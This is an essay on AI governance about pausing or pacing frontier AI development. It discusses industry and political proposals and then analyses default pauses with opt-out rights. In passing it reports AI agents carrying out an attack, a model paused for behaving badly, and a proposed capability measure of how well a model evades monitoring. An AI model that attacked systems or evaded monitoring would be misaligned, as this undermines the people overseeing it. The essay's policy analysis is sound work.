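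The pause does not seem to have limited the capabilities of OpenAI's models. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI had stopped one model because it behaved badly, and within two months it released another that was very good at hacking. That can satisfy a company that wants only better-behaved models, but it does not address the concern that capabilities are growing too fast.

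### Slowing down instead of stopping

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, citing the attack by OpenAI's agents and the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successor, so that progress keeps accelerating. He wanted companies to "pace" their work by taking long enough over each model to make it safe, and said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

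His plan had three parts. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Governments would also seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. He ranked these agreements by how hard they would be to reach (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, followed by testing before release, then a speed limit on self-improving AI. A full pause, or a large cut in the overall rate of development, would be hardest.

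Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the plan within days. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators but warned against letting "a handful of entities" control AI. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down.

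But nobody had agreed to a specific limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice, so its supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive and its opponents can attack measures that nobody has proposed. Leicht still prefers pacing to a pause, after which AI development might resume in worse circumstances. A pause is easier to check, however, because people can usually tell whether it is happening, while checking whether a company has slowed down requires estimating how fast it would otherwise have gone.

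### The president, and the case against

President Trump opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Washington called the proposal a hoax. Trump's administration had long favoured light regulation to keep the United States ahead of China. He later rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two governments had just agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

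On September 29, Trump offered the companies a voluntary accord instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of them signed it, agreeing to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even if it did, an audit could reveal a danger without obliging anyone to stop.

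Others objected to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied to Amodei that a few powerful laboratories in one country would end up agreeing on how fast everyone's technology could advance. He particularly disliked exempting them from competition law so that they could make such an agreement.

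The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a pause protects dominant firms. Whether it does depends on which companies it covers. If a rule stops all training above a fixed level of capability, the leaders can keep selling the best models on the market and no newcomer can overtake them. If it binds only the companies at the frontier, as Amodei proposes, smaller rivals can catch up while the leaders wait. The objection is most convincing where the leading companies write the rule together, because they could then choose limits that suit them. The outside evaluators Amodei relies on do not remove that danger, since they can check whether companies obey a limit without having any say in where it is set.

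### A permanent ban and a global moratorium

Some politicians and campaigners wanted much more than pacing. On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill's supporters had a model for a provisional ban in an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

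More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have also called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A global moratorium would answer the objection that a pause in one country helps its rivals. But it would require the kind of agreement that Amodei considers hardest to reach, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown any interest in one.

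The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence, which depends on officials recognising a system that nobody has yet built. If they recognise it too late, the ban will have achieved little. Amodei's plan starts with existing models but lets companies keep improving them, possibly until one is too capable to control.

### What Anthropic stopped in November

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay outlining a law. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The last rule closely resembles the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in February, but it would bind every company near the frontier, so Anthropic would not have to stop alone.

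The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version. It also delayed its next model and restricted releases, as Parekh and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, report:

| What Anthropic has stopped | What may continue | When it ends |
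|---|---|---|
| Using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors | Using it for safety and security work | 14 days after training finishes |
| The first stage of training its next frontier model, planned for November | Sales of current models | In January 2027, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety |
| General release of new frontier models | Sales of current models | When its tools for detecting misuse improve |

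Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on March 1. Under its own rule, its researchers could use the model to work on a successor from March 15. Under the proposed law, they would have to wait until a date between April 30 and May 30. They could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the longer wait would slow them by less than its full length. It would also give safety staff and outside evaluators time to look for problems before researchers used a flawed model to help build the next one, and that may be worth more than the lost speed.

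Amodei called the training delay, which lasts at least six weeks, substantial and said no particular incident had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security, after already moving dozens of others. Customers keep access to everything already available, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

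These are the company's own experiments, which it can end when it likes. Like the flu researchers in 2012, Anthropic has named a date and will itself judge whether enough has happened by then. Six weeks is also short compared with the acceleration Amodei describes. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

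Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. A single day's trading cannot show why they rose, but it undermines the idea that a newly listed company could never announce a short pause without alarming investors.

Amodei still rejects stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI can be safe and that authoritarian states must not build it first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is also a conditional promise to pause, but it includes no test or threshold by which outsiders could judge when Anthropic should stop.

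### A limit that two companies could share

By early December 2026, no law required any of this. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh notes. This improved the prospects for regulation, though Trump would remain president. The companies had begun to discuss what a shared limit might measure.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that each company commit to "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss falls as its predictions improve. A company would promise not to cross each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. This is another conditional promise to pause, but all the companies would adopt it, and it replaces a judgement about dangerous capabilities with a number.

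Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned against relying on loss alone, because it does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and developers reward good results.

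oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists figures from the post for several OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general capability. Another OpenAI model, o3, had a higher loss, about 0.902, but had been through much more reinforcement learning and scored 149. A rule against any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

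Kaplan raised other difficulties. Companies can shift the loss figure by changing how they train a model or set up the test. Each company measures loss on its own material, so OpenAI's figures cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's. A limit on loss might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be a more dangerous way to make progress. He proposed combining several measures, including general capability, how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He said Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others.

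Several measures would be harder to cheat than one, but companies would have more to argue about when the results conflicted. Someone would have to decide how many of the limits a model must cross before its developer stops. As of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had not announced a common limit, and Anthropic's next model was still scheduled for January.

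## Should the default be to pause, with a right to opt out?

OpenAI and Anthropic belong to no organisation that could pause them both. The schools of a city and the states of a union do, and such an organisation can adopt a default pause, which any member may leave. The case for this design combines four claims:

1. Most members keep whatever rule applies when they do nothing.
2. Waiting is valuable when harm may be irreversible and better knowledge is on its way.
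3. Members that disagree with a pause accept it more readily if they may leave it.
4. Members that leave produce evidence that helps the rest decide.

### How firmly defaults hold

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who got an option unless they declined it with people who had to ask for it. Making the option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. Results varied widely, with a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and worse for environmental decisions.

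Defaults are one kind of "nudge", a change in how someone presents a choice, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) argued that the average effect in a larger collection of nudge studies nearly vanishes after a correction for unpublished failures. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) replies that an average near zero can hide many real effects, since the same statistical models imply large differences between studies. For defaults in particular, Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of missing studies and found that, if anything, the missing ones had larger effects.

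All this evidence concerns individuals. A town council has to put a subject on its agenda, debate it and vote, so leaving a default takes more work than ticking a box. But councils also deliberate, and *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide.

Some evidence on organisations comes from *What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do?* (Listokin, 2009), which studied American state takeover laws that companies could change for themselves. Companies changed the defaults that favoured managers much less often than those that favoured investors. Managers strongly influence whether a company changes its rules, so a default probably lasts longest when it suits the people who could change it. The two international cases fit this. Only four of the 37 whaling commission members objected to the 1982 pause, but 19 of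 the 28 EU states used their right to refuse genetically modified crops in at least part of their territory. A default pause will hold among members that are indifferent or mildly in favour of it, and much less well among those that badly want the technology.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped introduce what economists now call quasi-option value. When a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, waiting keeps both choices open until people know more. Quasi-option value is the value of that knowledge. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with the example of a forest that could become farmland.

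Suppose the farmland would yield 70 this decade and 70 the next, while the forest would yield 20 this decade. Next decade the forest will yield 200 if one of its plants contains a useful drug and 20 if not, with equal probability. An owner who has to decide for good today should clear the forest, because clearing it brings 140, while keeping it brings 20 this decade and an average of 110 the next, or 130 in total.

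Now suppose the owner can wait ten years and will know by then whether the drug exists. The forest yields 20 in the meantime. If the drug exists, the owner keeps the forest and gets 200; if not, the owner clears it and gets 70. Those two outcomes average 135, so waiting yields 155 on average. That is 15 more than the best immediate decision, and this difference is the quasi-option value.

If ten years would bring no news about the drug, the owner who waited would get only 130 on average and would have done better to clear the forest at once. A pause has this kind of value only if research or some other source brings news. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. There, the value of a month's pause is the later risk that a laboratory's safety research removes, minus the risk that people run while waiting. In one numerical example, a 12-month pause lowers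 the probability of harm from 75 to 40 per cent, assuming the laboratory keeps learning throughout the year. If it learned nothing, the pause would only add to the risk.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where delay saves money that might be wasted but lets warming continue. It also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. The argument for waiting is sound, but it does not show that a particular pause would do more good than harm.

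### What members that leave can teach

Economists disagree about whether waiting is enough to learn if a technology is safe. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that people become more confident of its safety as time passes without a disaster, however few industries use it. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harms show up only when people use the technology, so people learn nothing about them during a complete pause.

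The numbers in this example are invented, but the reasoning follows Gans. A technology brings a benefit of 1 a year, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it also does harm of 3 a year. Using it everywhere for one year has an expected value of 1 minus 1.2, or −0.2, but shows whether it is harmful. If people can withdraw it, they will keep it for a second year only if it is harmless, which adds an expected 0.6 and brings the two-year total to 0.4. If they cannot withdraw it, the second year also has an expected value of −0.2, and the total is −0.4. So the technology is worth trying everywhere only if people can withdraw it.

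An opt-out allows a partial pause. Suppose the ten towns in the earlier example pause this technology and two of them opt out. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing a real harm in a given year equals the share of places using the technology, here 20 per cent. If the two towns report no harm for a year, the estimated risk falls from 40 per cent to 35, and after a second quiet year to 30. The other eight towns can then conclude that the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, since 30 per cent of 3 is less than 1. They could not conclude this after one year, because 35 per cent of 3 is slightly more than 1.

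We learn less than this from real opt-outs if the members that leave are unusual. A town that opts out may have better staff than the others, or may want the technology to succeed more than they do. Some harms also appear slowly. A school that lets young children use an AI tutor could have an excellent first year and still not know how well those children will read at 15. Members also have to report what happens, which the New Orleans police failed to do for two years.

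Less research supports the claim that members who disagree with a pause will accept it if they can opt out. The International Whaling Commission makes a similar claim about its members' right to object, but a member that already plans to opt out gives up nothing by agreeing. An opt-out also does little to satisfy people who think the activity is wrong, because it lets others continue.

### The unilateralist's curse

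A right to opt out lets one member's mistake affect everyone. Many people could have released European rabbits in Australia. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, expecting a few rabbits to do little harm, and they became the country's most hated pest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to explain that when any one of several groups can take a step that affects all of them, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one is badly wrong, even if they all mean well.

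Suppose each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups and a 10 per cent error rate, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

If each group must also get the agreement of its own independent reviewer, who errs 10 per cent of the time too, a harmful opt-out gets through only when both are wrong, which has a probability of 1 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten groups goes ahead then falls from about 65 per cent to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent, even though the reviewers are no more accurate than the groups.

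If lifting a pause requires everyone's consent, a single member can also mistakenly prolong a pause on something harmless. If each of ten members has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the activity dangerous, there is again a 65 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. Similarly, a single objection from a ratifying team at Rust can hold up a change to the AI policy.

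The table compares four rules for ten groups with independent errors of 10 per cent.

| What going ahead requires | If the step is harmful | If the step is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A group's own decision | 65% chance that at least one group takes it | On average, 1 group in 10 holds back needlessly |
| The group's decision and its reviewer's consent | 10% chance that at least one group takes it | On average, about 2 groups in 10 hold back needlessly |
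| The votes of at least six groups | About 1 chance in 7,000 that the groups approve it | About 1 chance in 600 that all ten hold back |
| The consent of all ten groups | 1 chance in 10 billion that the groups approve it | 65% chance that all ten hold back |

Majority voting does best by far. Bostrom and colleagues recommend it as one remedy, along with sharing information and deferring to the group, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". But a majority vote binds the minority, so it removes the opt-out and the evidence that comes with it. Requiring a reviewer's consent keeps both, though it stops an additional one in ten groups from doing something harmless.

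### When mistakes are not independent

Those figures depend on the groups and reviewers making mistakes independently. If a reviewer reads only the applicant's own safety study, a flaw in that study may mislead both. If the reviewer shares half of a group's mistakes, a harmful opt-out has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 40 per cent. If the reviewer shares all of the group's mistakes, the chance that at least one gets through is back to 65 per cent.

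Mistakes that the groups share have a different effect. If all ten rely on the same report, and misjudge only if it is wrong, the chance that any of them goes ahead is just 10 per cent, but if one does, all ten do. Majority voting then loses its advantage, because all the groups vote the wrong way.

Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. If the simulation's underlying scores have a moderate correlation of 0.5, all 14 are wrong about once in 66 questions. An organisation would do better with one reviewer who collects separate evidence than with several who have read the same files.

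The risk that a group leaves wrongly also grows if members can apply repeatedly. If each of the ten groups reconsiders every year and makes a fresh mistake 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one wrongly leaves within three years is 96 per cent, or 26 per cent with independent reviewers. These figures are too high, because a group's mistakes are surely related from one year to the next. Whaling countries had only one short period in which to object.

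Critics doubt that the curse is so common or so bad. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that groups largely escape it if they allow for their own fallibility. Bostrom and colleagues agree in principle. In one of their examples, a group that knows three others could act should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by about the size of a typical error. But they doubt that people can make such adjustments reliably.

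They also concede that history gives their principle mixed support. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept them secret if he had deferred to the other officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its criticism on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may be more likely to remember mavericks who were right than those who were wrong. This dispute matters less for an organisation that lets its members apply to leave a pause, because a dissenter can argue openly for leaving instead of having to either obey the pause or defy it.

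### Harm that spreads, and rivals that cannot wait

The arithmetic depends on one group's mistake harming everybody. That was true of the rabbits, and it would be true of an engineered virus. When harm crosses boundaries, a single opt-out can defeat the pause, and the members that stayed in it forgo the technology without getting the protection. The objection has no good answer for such activities, so an organisation should not allow opt-outs from a pause on them. But a school that wrongly allows a chatbot mostly harms its own pupils, and other schools can learn from its mistake.

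Acemoglu and Lensman similarly suggest that if regulators cannot set separate taxes for each industry, they may do best to keep a new technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk of disaster is low enough. Other industries can adopt it in the meantime.

Competition might also lead members to opt out one by one. A town whose shops deliver by drone may attract customers from neighbouring towns, giving those towns a reason to opt out too. Companies also have a reason to hurry because they get the profits from a new technology but bear only part of the damage, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model.

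Rivals do not always gain by breaking a pause. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two states that have agreed to hold back on AI. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth 0, then a state that breaks the agreement at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe can expect 0.9 times 1.5 times its chance of winning. It does better than by keeping the agreement only if that chance is above 74 per cent, so two evenly matched states would do better to keep it.

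This depends heavily on the value of winning. If it were 3 instead of 1.5, a 37 per cent chance would be enough, and both states would be tempted. Each state must also be able to check that the other is complying, because the agreement is worth nothing to a state whose rival has secretly broken it. An organisation can meet both conditions more easily, because it can inspect its members and reduce what they gain by leaving, for example by requiring them to share their results or letting only a few leave at a time.

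### Whether restraint lasts

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, sums up three case studies by AI Impacts, a research group. In each, people held back from a technology that promised very large benefits:

- Climate engineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting warming, at perhaps a thousandth of that cost, but nobody has deployed it at scale.
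- Many countries have blocked or slowed nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- Researchers could have tested COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. They did not run the first such trial until several vaccines already had approval.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology for a long time, especially when enforceable rules support them. His main doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue the technology. The benefits of cleaner air or a cooler climate are spread across millions of people, so no single company could have captured them. AI companies expect to keep much more of their products' value.

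In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas gives a much longer list of cases of restraint. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember existing weapons more easily than those nobody built. He also warns that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier, such as a long development period with nothing to sell.

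Both surveys cover only cases in which people held back, so they show that restraint can last but not how often it does. Many of Maas's examples were not pauses. Governments dropped some projects because of cost, political infighting or doubts that they would work.

Several examples also support the complaint that a pause can outlast the reason for it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Korzekwa describes how opponents of climate engineering cite the lack of evidence that it is safe, but also oppose the small experiments that could provide it. Nuclear plants in the United States stopped getting cheaper around 1970, when opposition and regulation gave builders less practice. High costs then became another reason to build few plants.

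Officials have little incentive to break this circle. Korzekwa notes that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for refusing something good. An expiry date helps a little by forcing a decision, as in Switzerland. An opt-out helps by letting some members gain experience while the pause continues. But if members need a reviewer's consent to opt out, the reviewer may be as reluctant to approve as any other regulator.

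### Hidden use and uneven costs

People who want a forbidden technology may use it secretly. Korzekwa mentions the Soviet Union's biological weapons research, which continued in secret despite the norm against it. Secret use is worse than open use in one respect, because nobody else learns from the accidents. Allowing people to opt out of the pause gives them less reason to hide, as Rust's experiment probably does for programmers who use AI, but this works only if the terms are tolerable. A school that has to wait a year for an answer may tell its teachers to use their own phones.

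A pause can also harm people who had no part in choosing it. Patients wait longer for a vaccine, and people living near coal plants breathe dirtier air when a state builds no reactors. The members that need a technology most may be the least able to apply to opt out. For example, a small school district with a single overworked principal may struggle to write as good an application as a large district with lawyers.

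An organisation can reduce this second inequality by writing standard terms that any member can adopt. Listokin found that ready-made terms helped companies use some provisions that did not apply to them by default. Quick exemptions for urgent needs would help patients and others who cannot wait. Neither measure fully answers the objection, because some people will belong to a member whose leaders do not want to opt out.

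### Setting the terms

The right to opt out should depend on where the harm would fall. If a member can contain the harm and stop the activity, it should be free to leave the pause if its own governing body decides to. If the harm could reach outsiders, they should have a say too. Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether a vote should include everyone affected by a step or only those able to take it, and leave the question open. For an opt-out, a reasonable compromise is to let neighbouring members object within a fixed period. If the harm could spread without limit, no member should be able to leave on its own.

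Giving written reasons for opting out takes little effort and is useful even when nobody can reject them. Writing them makes a member's leaders consider the risks, and later reviewers can see which expectations turned out to be wrong. Reporting matters more, because the other members learn nothing without it. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. For an opt-out to serve that purpose, the member should measure existing conditions before it starts, report failures as well as successes, and agree in advance what would make it stop. A member that does not report should lose the opt-out.

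A second approval is worth the delay when a mistake would be hard to reverse. The reviewer should not depend on the applicant for evidence or money, and should have to explain a refusal as fully as an approval. The reviewer should also have a deadline, so that it cannot block an opt-out by never answering. When an activity is reversible and its effects are local, a member usually needs only to notify the organisation, because a reviewer would mostly hold back harmless experiments.

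The organisation should set a date for reviewing the default, late enough for members that opted out to have learned something. In the ten-town example, that takes two years if two towns have opted out and three if only one has. If no member has opted out by the review date, the reviewers will have no experience to draw on, and the organisation should arrange its own trial before renewing the pause.
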